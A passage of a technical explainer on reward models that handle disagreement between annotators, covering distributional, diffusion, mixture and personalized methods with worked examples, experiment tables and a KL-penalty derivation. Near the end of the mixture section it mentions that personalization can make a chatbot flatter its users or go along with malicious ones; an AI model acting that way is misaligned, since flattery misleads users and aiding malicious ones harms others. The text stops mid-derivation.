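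Giving more weight to strong preferences would help those students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous. Comparisons alone also don't contain enough information to weight preferences by strength. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0, while half the people value answer B at $3$ and the other half value it at $-1$, for an average of $+1$. If the values for B were $1$ and $-3$ instead, its average would be $-1$, but everyone would make the same choices. No algorithm could use those choices to distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited data.

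The ranking does match average values if people's deviations from each answer's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. Ordinary carelessness may roughly fit this, but groups with opposite tastes don't. In the example with A, B and C, anyone who likes A more than average likes B less than average, and nobody deviates on C.

### Giving each answer a spread

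Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version of their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. Treating the scores of two answers as independent draws from bell curves, it predicts that A beats B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

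where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Another version puts probabilities on ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent several peaks. Both learn from ordinary comparisons.

Anonymous comparisons can reveal a spread in an answer's scores. Suppose annotators compare A with a good answer, which both groups score at 1.5, and a bad one, which both score at $-1.5$. A wins 33% of the time against the good answer and 67% against the bad one. If each answer had one score, these rates would imply that the good answer beats the bad one 81% of the time, but it actually wins 95%. A wide distribution for A and narrow ones for the others can fit all three rates.

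An answer that is hard to judge would also do better than expected against good answers and worse than expected against bad ones. The spread therefore measures how inconsistent the judgments are, but not whether the inconsistency comes from conflicting wishes or from error.

To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had chosen either the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half by the opposite criterion. This makes the conflict partly artificial. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs, each containing a safe and a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

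| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained only on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, trained only on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
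| Ten scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank answers by the score at the 1% point of their distribution, which is close to the worst case. All of the improvement came from this ranking rule, since ranking by the mean did worse than the ordinary model. The method also detected the conflict without being given information about it. In the version with a mean and spread, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when the criteria were mixed, compared with 77% and 89% when the model learned from each criterion alone.

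Caution makes sense when some annotators object that an answer is harmful, but it suits differences in taste less well. If both groups score C at $-1.5$, C has the best worst case, because A and B each get $-2$ from one of the groups. A cautious policy would then give everyone an answer that nobody likes. The experiments didn't test this or train a policy.

### Diffusion Reward Models

A bell curve represents conflicting tastes poorly. It can give A a wide spread, but it would peak at 0, a score that neither group gives A. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a reward model that can learn a distribution of almost any shape. Like the diffusion policies discussed earlier, the model turns random noise into an output in several steps, but its output is a score. Scoring the same answer 32 times with different noise gives a rough picture of the distribution.

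The main version learned from 569,000 answers with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The other version learned from 273,000 pairwise comparisons, which contain no ratings, so the researchers made up targets symmetrical around zero, with the preferred answer one point above the rejected one.

These invented targets make peaks hard to interpret. If half the annotators chose an answer and half rejected it, its targets would be $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, which looks like real disagreement. But a mediocre answer that everyone agrees about would also get both targets if it beat worse answers and lost to better ones. An additional Bradley–Terry loss pushes the scores toward the right order, but it doesn't determine what the peaks mean.

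Wang and colleagues tested the version trained on ratings against answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 24% of answers had both low and high ratings. The model's predicted distributions were closer to the human ratings than those of a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every answer. The average distance, measured by how far ratings would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the human one, was 0.80 for the model and 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the model also did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others.

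The model gave separate peaks to 63% of the answers with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also to 38% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate peaks are therefore some evidence that people disagree, but not enough to conclude that they do. The human ratings are also a noisy standard, since gaps between a handful of ratings can arise by chance.

The spread of an answer's possible scores was useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, leaving out the 30% of decisions where the answers' score distributions overlapped most raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.3 points. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score before picking one raised accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 points.

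Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with the reward model. It scored 74.8 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for chatbots trained with ordinary reward models. These results support the reward model, but they don't show that the peaks are useful, because the researchers averaged all 32 samples and all 19 qualities into one number before training the policy. If half the samples score A at $+2$ and half at $-2$, the policy receives a reward of 0, as it would from an ordinary model.

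Better data would help check such distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of annotators who chose each answer, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that datasets with individual annotators' labels are scarce. *Whose Gold?* also shows how overall results can hide disagreement. Two groups of annotators disagreed substantially about individual answers, yet their judgments produced the same ranking of six chatbots.

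### Can a reward model separate disagreement from uncertainty?

A wide distribution may mean that people firmly want different things or that nobody is sure. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to separate these cases by giving a reward model several scoring heads, which they call experts. Each expert $k$ scores an answer with a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$. They intend real disagreement to show up as different means and uncertainty as large standard deviations.

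Training has two stages. In the first, the experts learn from comparisons, and each predicts that the winner $y_w$ beats the loser $y_l$ with probability

$$P_k\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(y_w)-\mu_k(y_l)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\big(s_k(y_w)^2+s_k(y_l)^2\big)}}\right).$$

A large standard deviation moves the prediction toward 50% and weakens the comparison's effect on the expert's means. Comparisons that don't fit the preferences an expert has learned can therefore have little effect on it, and other experts can learn from them instead. In the second stage, the experts stay fixed while the router, another part of the network, learns to set each expert's weight based on the prompt.

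The model separates ignorance from disagreement imperfectly. Zhou and colleagues prove that an expert's standard deviation rises when a label contradicts its prediction. This can happen because the expert hasn't learned enough to predict well, or because it has learned one group's preferences and the label comes from the other group. Disagreement shows up in the means only if another expert learns to predict the conflicting labels, which the training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

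A less obvious weakness of the formula for combining experts is that it compares every expert's score for the winner with every expert's score for the loser, even when the two scores come from different experts. Suppose one expert gives A and B the scores 3 and 2, and another gives them $-2$ and $-3$. Both score A higher. But with equal weights and small standard deviations, the formula gives A only a 75% chance of winning, because the second expert's score for A is lower than the first's for B. The first stage doesn't prevent this, because it uses only differences between scores from the same expert.

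The experiments give some support to the intended division of labor. One dataset contains pairs of answers whose ranking reverses when the criterion changes, for example from factual accuracy to humor. The experts were trained on it without the criteria, and they split into groups that ranked answers in opposite ways. On another dataset, where the criteria are more compatible, the experts' rankings were positively correlated. The standard deviations were about 25% higher on an unfamiliar benchmark than on familiar data, as they should be if they measure uncertainty. But the experiments used criteria to simulate disagreement, so they don't show that the experts would identify real groups of people.

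PRISM's accuracy on the dataset with reversing preferences was 83.2%, compared with 65.9% for an ordinary reward model. The comparison favors PRISM because it could also learn from information about the criterion. MiCRo, another mixture model with that information, reached 82.2%.

Asking the same people twice would test the separation more directly. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between how often people contradict each other and how often they contradict themselves is exactly half the variance between people's average choices. In the example with two groups, the gap for A and B is 46.5 percentage points. It would be zero if everyone were merely unsure. A model that separates the two causes should give different means when there are two groups and large standard deviations when everyone is unsure.

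Zhou and colleagues also trained policies with PRISM. On a chatbot benchmark, the smallest policy scored 3.75 with a reward that used the means and standard deviations, 3.05 with the means alone and 2.3 with an ordinary reward model. Two larger policies also did best with the full reward. The appendix's formula for this reward uses squared differences from a reference answer, so a much worse answer would score as well as a much better one, though the program presumably tracks whether an answer is better or worse. The policy still receives one number per answer, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation.

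### What should a policy do with a two-peaked score?

The best choice depends on whether a good compromise exists and whether the policy can find out what the user wants. The table shows how people would score the outcomes if the groups were the same size.

| What the policy does | If both groups score C at 1.5 | If both groups score C at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest average | C: 1.5 for everyone | A or B: +2 for half, −2 for half |
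| Picks the best worst case | C: 1.5 for everyone | C: −1.5 for everyone |
| Flips a coin between A and B | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Learns the user's group first | +2 for everyone | +2 for everyone |

When C is bad, both groups do better on average with a coin flip than with C. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off, and that standard would rule out C.

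Learning the user's group always gives the best result, but it isn't always worth the effort. Asking a question gains only half a point over a good compromise, but two points over the best average when the compromise is bad.

Two-peaked scores alone don't show whether asking would help, though. Suppose A and B each get $+2$ from half the people and $-2$ from the other half. The people who love A may hate B, so asking helps everyone. Or the same people may love both while the rest hate both, so choosing between A and B can't help anyone. The distribution for each answer is the same in both cases, and so is the 50% split between A and B. A diffusion reward model scores each answer separately, so it doesn't capture whether the people who love A also love B. PRISM can capture this because the same expert scores both answers.

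Asking helps only if the policy can still give the answer the user wants. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained language models toward one side of questions about cultural values. The models became worse at answering from the other side, even when the prompt explicitly told them to.

If the policy can't ask, developers can decide how often each kind of answer should appear. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from such a target. Let $p(s)$ be how often the best policy under the usual objective would give answers of kind $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the target. With the penalty, the best policy's frequencies become

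$$p^*(s)\propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\delta}{\beta+\delta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $\delta$ the strength of the new one. Suppose ordinary training would give 98% detailed answers and 2% brief ones, and the target is half of each. With $\delta=\beta$, the policy gives about 88% detailed and 12% brief answers. Within each kind, the relative probabilities stay as they were, so the policy still favors the best detailed answers and the best brief ones.

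Weakening the KL penalty alone does not eliminate any kind of answer with a positive target, but it can make that kind's share very small. If the target is half for each of two kinds and $\delta=1$, a reward gap of four points can leave the less rewarded kind with less than 2% of answers.

Dierking and colleagues use another language model to judge which perspective an answer expresses. They compare the target mix of perspectives with the mix across many prompts rather than for each prompt. In a preliminary test with two settings, training increased the reward on one value question while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target. However, a policy could meet a target for the overall mix by always giving detailed recipes and brief gift advice, which would not help someone who wanted a brief recipe.

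## Mixture reward models

When half the annotators want detail and half want brevity, one score per answer can't represent both wishes. A mixture reward model has several score functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, called components, ideally one for each group of annotators. It predicts a comparison by averaging the components' predictions:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k=1.$$

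The weight $\alpha_k$ is the share of comparisons that come from group $k$. One component can score the detailed answer A at $+2$ and the brief answer B at $-2$, while the other does the reverse. The mixture averages the components' probabilities and keeps both score functions, so a developer can later use whichever one fits the user. Averaging the scores would give both answers 0 and erase the disagreement. A reward with several prototypes, by contrast, gives each behavior only one score.

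### One round of expectation-maximization

Comparisons rarely come with group labels. The standard solution is expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which component produced each comparison and refitting the components to those estimates.

Suppose six annotators each compare the same detailed and brief answers, and four pick the detailed one. With two components, each needs only one number, the detailed answer's lead in score. We start with leads of $+1$ and $-1$ and equal weights. The expectation step then computes how much of each choice to credit to each component:

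$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\alpha_k\,P_k(\text{choice } i)}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,P_j(\text{choice } i)}.$$

| Choice | Number | Probability under component 1 | Probability under component 2 | Credit to component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 4 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Brief | 2 | 27% | 73% | 27% |

In the maximization step, component 1 counts as having produced $4\times0.73=2.92$ detailed choices and $2\times0.27=0.54$ brief ones. That is 3.46 of the six choices, so its weight becomes 58%, and its lead becomes $\ln(2.92/0.54)=1.69$. Component 2 gets a weight of 42% and a lead of $-0.31$. The mixture now predicts a detailed choice 67% of the time, which matches the data, so further rounds change nothing. In a real reward model, the components are neural networks, the maximization step trains them on the weighted comparisons, and the two steps repeat many times.

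Starting from leads of $+3$ and $-3$ instead gives a weight of 65% for component 1 and leads of 3.69 and $-2.31$ for the two components. This mixture also fits the data perfectly, so the starting guess, rather than the data, determined what the groups look like.

The outcome changes if the six choices come from three people who each chose twice, two of them always picking detailed and one always brief. The expectation step then multiplies the probabilities of each person's two choices, and assigns a person who chose detailed twice to component 1 with 88% probability. Further rounds push the weights toward two thirds and one third, and each component's predictions become more certain. Three people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but linking each person's choices gives the method information it can use to separate the two preferences.

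### Why pairs can hide the groups

Longer rankings can also help. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks a favorite from all $m$ answers, then a favorite from the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking answer $y$ is $e^{r(y)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over the remaining answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

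*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations that short rankings can't distinguish. In the first, half the people rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. If each person ranks only two or three of the answers, both populations produce the same data. In both, half the people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D. These are the same people in the first population and different people in the second, but short rankings can't show this because nobody ranks all four answers.

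Li and colleagues adapt a 2016 result by Zhao, Piech and Xia to prove that rankings of $m$ answers can't always identify $k$ groups if $m\le 2k-1$. Suppose there are $2k$ components that score all answers equally except one, which is the same answer for every component but gets a different score from each. The probability of a ranking then depends only on that answer's position, so $m$ numbers describe everything a component predicts. Because $2k$ is greater than $m$, some weighted combination of the components' predictions, with positive and negative weights, must sum to zero. Separating the positive terms from the negative ones gives two different mixtures that assign the same probability to every ranking.

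This shows only that some mixtures cannot be recovered. Given unlimited data, almost all mixtures of $M$ groups can be recovered from rankings of $m$ answers if $M\le\lfloor (m-2)/2\rfloor!$. Under this factorial bound, the number of groups guaranteed to be recoverable grows quickly with the length of the rankings.

| Groups | Some mixtures are unrecoverable with rankings of up to | Almost all are recoverable with rankings of at least |
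|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 answers | 6 answers |
| 4 | 7 answers | 8 answers |
| 12 | 23 answers | 10 answers |

The last row looks contradictory, but between 10 and 23 answers the unrecoverable mixtures are rare exceptions.

In a simulation, Li and colleagues represented each answer as a list of numbers. One group of annotators ranked answers by the first number, another by the second, and so on. With three or four groups, a language model trained on pairs of answers sorted annotators into their groups barely better than chance, even after 100,000 comparisons. It recovered the groups when trained on rankings of more than two answers.

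The theorems treat every answer's score as a separate unknown, but real reward models compute scores from features that many answers share, so a comparison of two recipes can help explain a comparison of two poems. Pairwise comparisons may therefore reveal more in practice than the theorems guarantee, though how much more depends on the features.

### A robot, a banana and three shelves

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to robotics. A robot had to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf was for fruit but was already full, so adding the banana might make other fruit fall. The top shelf had some space but usually held cooked meals, and the bottom shelf had plenty of space but held toys. People reasonably disagreed about which shelf was best.

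The researchers recorded 351 trajectories, combining three shelves, three speeds, three ways of gripping the banana and 13 positions on the shelf. Each component scored a trajectory by a weighted sum of 13 features, such as which shelf the robot used and whether anything fell. Twenty-six people took part in pairs. For each question, the program picked one member of the pair at random, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that person ranked six trajectories. The learning method had no information about who answered.

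To save the participants' time, the program chose some questions by how much their answers should reveal about the weights. Predictions improved faster at first with these questions than with random ones, but after 15 rankings the predictions were about equally good. The advantage was larger in a second study with a simulated moon lander, where learning from the chosen questions took about 35% less data than learning from random ones.

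The moon lander study also shows that components can represent different tasks instead of different people. For each question, each participant received one of two instructions at random, either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, so the two components had to represent two tasks that the same person was judging.

In simulations with data from two reward functions, a learned mixture of two became more accurate as rankings accumulated, but a single learned reward function did not. Another simulation used data from five reward functions and rankings of six trajectories, although the guarantee for five groups requires eight. Mixtures of five or seven components predicted best, and only a single component did significantly worse. Shared features probably helped, since each trajectory had only three. The study with the real robot measured how well the mixture predicted new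 rankings, but not whether the robot put the banana where each person wanted it.

### MoPLEx and borrowed answers

MoPLEx, a method from Li and colleagues, lengthens human rankings of chatbot answers because few people will rank as many as 24. It generates extra answers with an untuned language model and places them below the answers that people ranked. It then fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models by expectation-maximization. Scoring 32 answers with 12 components takes 384 evaluations per ranking, so MoPLEx computes a few scores exactly and estimates the others from them. This cut memory use by up to two thirds.

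The first test used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four answers per prompt on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The researchers treated each criterion as a group and kept only cases where the criteria produced different rankings, which left 3,612 for training. The second test used PERSONA, which contains pairwise choices from 12 profiles that differ in age, sex and race. The table shows how often each method assigned a ranking to the right group and how often it ordered two answers correctly.

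| Method | UltraFeedback: right group | UltraFeedback: right order | PERSONA: right group | PERSONA: right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | – | 63.3% | – | 57.7% |
| Best earlier mixture | 27.2% | 60.6% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

On UltraFeedback, random guessing would identify the right group 25% of the time, so the earlier mixtures, which learn from pairs, recovered almost none of the group structure. Replacing MoPLEx's mixture with a single Plackett–Luce model lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs from 75.0% to 65.5%, and this comparison is a fairer measure of what the mixture adds. The ordering figures assume that someone has already matched the right component to each group.

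On PERSONA, MoPLEx identified the profile from one choice 57% of the time. A choice between two answers has only two possible outcomes, so if all 12 profiles had judged the same pairs equally often, no method could have been right more than two times in 12, or 17%. The prompts or the answers themselves must therefore have contained a lot of information about the profile.

I also doubt that the borrowed answers solve the identifiability problem the way the theory suggests. Li and colleagues prove that longer rankings suffice if the generated answers have distinct scores, but the proof uses the probabilities of rankings with a generated answer at the top. MoPLEx always puts those answers at the bottom, for every group, so their position gives no information about which group an annotator belongs to. Leaving them out did lower performance on UltraFeedback by 4.3 points, so they help in practice,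 perhaps by giving every component examples of poor answers.

### Knowing the groups isn't enough

A mixture that has found the right groups can still predict badly when it has no information about whose choice it is predicting. With equal weights, the mixture for A and B contains both groups' scores but still gives each answer a 50% chance, as an ordinary reward model does.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a lower bound on the resulting error. For one pair of answers, let $p_k$ be the probability that group $k$ picks the first, and let $\rho$ be the share of the smallest of the $K$ groups. Compared with a perfect predictor that has information about the group, any predictor without it has an extra loss of at least

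$$2\rho K\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_K).$$

For A and B, the probabilities are 98% and 2%, so the bound is 0.46 nats. The actual extra loss is 0.60.

The published theorem averages each group's probabilities over many pairs before computing the variance. If the two answers come from the same language model in random order, that average is 50% for every group, so the bound is zero. The version for a single pair avoids this problem. Shen and colleagues present the result as a limitation of the single Bradley–Terry model, but the proof also applies to a mixture whose weights don't depend on the user. To do better, the reward model needs information about which component applies.

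### Inferring the group from past choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, gets this information from a user's earlier comparisons. One network, the encoder, turns them into a distribution over a hidden variable $z$, a list of numbers that describes the user. A second network computes the reward $r(y,z)$ from a behavior $y$ and a sample of $z$. If $h$ is the user's history, training maximizes

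$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid h)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,z)-r(y_l,z)\big)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's other choices. The second keeps the encoder's distribution $q$ close to a common starting distribution $p$, so that $z$ carries only information that improves those predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for moving away from $p$. VPL has a continuous range of score functions instead of a fixed number of components. It requires comparisons to be grouped by user, but doesn't require the users' identities.

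Two of the researchers' plots show what happens without $z$. In a simulated maze, some users wanted a robot to reach one goal and others wanted it to reach another, and each user always preferred the position closer to their own goal. An ordinary reward model averaged the two groups' reward functions, and the policy trained on it went to the wrong place. A position between the goals is fairly close to both, so it resembles the compromise answer C when both groups score C well.

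The other plot comes from a simulated home, where users ranked five places for a bowl and most put the desk first. Poddar and colleagues show that the ordinary reward model learned the majority's preference and did not capture the other users' preferences. No location between the desk and the sofa was available as a compromise. VPL recovered the separate rewards in both cases and also outperformed the other methods in the home with 100 simulated users.

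Training a policy on these rewards was also a problem because comparisons determine only differences between scores, and the learned scores varied over a much wider range for some values of $z$ than for others. The researchers replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to a sample of other states. This average is always between 0 and 1 and amounts to a separate Borda count for each user. This change raised success rates in the maze. Choosing informative questions also let the policy adapt to a user with half as many comparisons.

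In their first language experiment, Poddar and colleagues used GPT-4 to write sentences about pets. Two simulated groups both liked birds best and rabbits least but disagreed about cats and dogs. Other tests simulated two or four users who each judged UltraFeedback answers by one criterion. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on GPT-2, including one that uses distributional preference learning.

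| Test | Ordinary reward model | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats against dogs | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| All pets | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Two criteria | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four criteria | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The gap in the third row is partly due to how the data was filtered. Poddar and colleagues removed all pairs on which the two users agreed, so any reward model without information about the user gets about half of the remaining pairs wrong. The result shows that VPL can tell the users apart, but not how much it would help on everyday prompts. With only one kind of user, they measured 77.2% for VPL and 77.0% for an ordinary reward model, so VPL's extra components did not lower accuracy.

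### Placing users between ideal points

A user may also lie somewhere between the groups. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, model this with an old idea from psychology, the ideal point. Each person has a favorite point in embedding space and prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. PAL learns $K$ shared points $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and gives user $i$ the ideal point

$$a^{(i)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(i)}_k\,p_k,$$

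where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. If $f$ is a learned embedding, the user's reward for an answer $x$ is $-\lVert f(x)-f(a^{(i)})\rVert^2$. Another version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, which makes sense because the ideal recipe differs from the ideal love letter.

Sharing the points saves data. With five shared points, a new user adds only four unknown weights, since the fifth follows from the others. But PAL gives each user a centroid-like reward, so the problem with averages can recur within one user's preferences. Suppose a user is equally happy to pass the pillar at $-1$ or $+1$. If $f$ leaves positions unchanged, the pillar scores higher than the right path when the ideal point $a$ is below $0.5$, and higher than the left path when $a$ is above $-0.5$. Every ideal point meets at least one of these conditions, so the pillar then scores higher than at least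 one safe path. A learned embedding could map both safe paths to the same point, but nothing in the model guarantees it.

Chen and colleagues also point out that many preference datasets come from annotators who followed rigid instructions about what to prefer. These instructions remove much of the disagreement that a mixture is supposed to capture.

### Routing by context

Shen and colleagues' method, MiCRo, lets the mixture weights depend on the prompt and on any stated wishes. It first trains several linear layers on top of a frozen reward model, using ordinary comparisons. An added training term pulls the weights of these components toward equality so that none dominates. A small router network then learns from about 50 examples per criterion how to set the weights. Each example has a description, such as a request for clear and easy-to-follow instructions.

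For each example, the router's target weight for component $k$ is the component's current weight multiplied by $e^{-L_k/\tau}$, where $L_k$ is its loss, then rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. At $\tau=1$, this is exactly the expectation step described above. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, which gives almost all the weight to the component with the lowest loss.

The components learned different things, even though they were trained on pairs. On the RPR dataset, one component correctly ordered 100% of the pairs about clarity but 33% of those about creativity. Another correctly ordered 28% of the clarity pairs and 90% of the creativity pairs. This supports the view that shared features can partly make up for short rankings.

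The table compares average accuracy across criteria, using frozen reward models with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Single reward model | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, 3 billion | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| RPR, 8 billion | 62.2% | 60.6% | 84.4% |
| HelpSteer2, 3 billion | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 74.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

In three of the four rows, a mixture with fixed weights scores within two points of a single reward model, as one would expect from the error bound. The exception is the 78.4% in the first row, which I suspect is a mistake because the paper reports the same nine scores, one for each criterion, for a mixture trained on a different dataset.

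Routing helps a lot on RPR but only a little on HelpSteer2, where criteria such as helpfulness and correctness often agree. The comparison also favors MiCRo, because its router sees a description of the criterion and the single reward model doesn't. When the researchers trained on other data and tested on RPR, the gains over a single reward model were 1.0 and 3.8 points.

A description works for users with no history, but a history can be more informative. With 16 labeled examples per criterion instead of a description, the same components reached 89.7% on RPR in the smaller model.

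### What can go wrong

Choosing too few components does more harm than choosing too many. On RPR, which has nine criteria, Shen and colleagues found that five components were too few. Extra components mostly received low weights, but the router needed more examples to learn which component to use. The researchers suggest merging components that make nearly the same predictions.

Small groups are harder for a mixture to capture because ignoring them adds little to the training loss. Suppose 2% of people always want brevity and everyone else always wants detail. A single reward model that predicts detail 98% of the time has an average loss of 0.10 nats per comparison, compared with 0.69 when the groups are equal in size. Training may therefore use an extra component to fit a minor difference within the majority instead. MiCRo pushes the component weights toward equality, which keeps components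 in use but doesn't ensure that one of them represents the small group.

Members of a small group also have to provide more evidence of which group they belong to. Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another, and people choose according to their group's taste 80% of the time. The table shows the probability a reward model should assign to a user belonging to the smaller group.

| Choices that fit the smaller group | Probability that the user belongs to it |
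|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 88% |

Only questions on which the groups disagree count toward this. If the groups agree that birds are nicer than rabbits, a user who says so reveals nothing about their view of cats and dogs.

With no history, the reward model can only use the overall mix. Poddar and colleagues tested something close to this by flipping labels in users' histories. With 25% of labels flipped, VPL still beat the other methods, and longer histories made it more robust. With 50% flipped, a history contains no information, and VPL did about as well as an ordinary reward model. A developer should still avoid drawing one $z$ at random for a new user, because the user would get a random group's preferences instead of a compromise.

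A component can also capture labeling errors. If everyone wants detail but 10% of the labels are wrong, a second component with reversed scores and a weight of 10% fits the comparisons perfectly. Real minorities seldom disagree with the majority about everything, so a component that reverses all of the main component's scores is a warning sign. Linking labels to annotators also helps distinguish random mistakes from a real minority, because random mistakes are scattered across annotators. At a 10% error rate, the chance that one person gets ten labels in a row wrong is one in ten billion. But someone who misreads the rating scale reverses every label, so that person's labels look exactly like those of a consistent minority.

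Some components may represent preferences that developers don't want to serve. Shen and colleagues propose testing each component on safety datasets and switching off any that scores harmful answers highly. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that personalization can also make a chatbot flatter its users or go along with malicious ones.

### One person can accept several behaviors

A mixture is designed to separate people, or at least judgments made for different reasons. It doesn't ensure that any component gives high scores to everything one person would accept. A component that scores answers by closeness to a single point can be just as narrow as a centroid reward. A more flexible component can have two peaks, as in the banana task, where the features let one component score the top and bottom shelves equally.

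Even with flexible components, a trained mixture can represent indifference as disagreement between annotators. Suppose every annotator at the pillar is happy to pass on either side and picks one at random. A single component that scores left and right equally fits anonymous comparisons of the two perfectly, but so do two components, one for people who supposedly insist on the left and one for people who supposedly insist on the right. If the developer uses the two-component version, a user who happened to choose left a few times is assigned the reward for people who insist on the left. The robot may then take a long detour to avoid passing on the right, which this user wouldn't have minded. Asking people the same question twice, or letting them declare a tie, would reveal the mistake.

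### Offering several responses

A chatbot can sometimes avoid the problem by showing several answers and letting the user choose. In the example with A and B, showing both gives everyone a score of $+2$, even if the developer doesn't know which group the user belongs to. This also suits users who like both answers, or who want a detailed answer on some days and a brief one on others.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies how well offering several answers can work. A policy offers $k$ answers, a rival policy offers one, and a randomly chosen user picks a favorite from all of them. The right policy can guarantee that, whatever the rival offers, the user picks one of its answers at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time, which is 67% with two answers and 90% with nine.

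The argument is based on a hypothetical game in which $k+1$ players each submit one answer and try to have theirs picked. If all of them use the same policy, each wins $1/(k+1)$ of the time. At an equilibrium of this game, no player can do better by switching, so a rival facing $k$ answers from the equilibrium policy wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

Offering a user several answers helps only if the answers differ. If a policy gives A and B equally often, two independent draws will include a given user's favorite 75% of the time, and four draws will include it 94% of the time. A policy that always gives A will repeat it in all four draws, which doesn't help users who prefer B.

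Choosing takes effort, and few people will read four long reports to find the one they like. Users who can't recognize a mistake may also pick the answer that sounds most confident. A robot can't pass a pillar on both sides, although it could show the two routes on a screen before it moves. But every choice is also a comparison linked to the user who made it, which VPL needs and most preference datasets lack.

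## Why training drops acceptable behaviors

Offering a user several answers works only if the policy still produces more than one kind of answer. A policy can lose all but one kind even when the reward model scores every kind highly, because training turns small differences in score or starting probability into very large differences in how often each kind appears.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

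Training usually maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The second form follows from the first because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Its denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, but dividing by the total, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution:

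$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

The policy can't change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy, and training that worked perfectly would end there. Researchers had known this formula for years. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues use it to ask whether the best policy is itself varied. For two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels, which leaves

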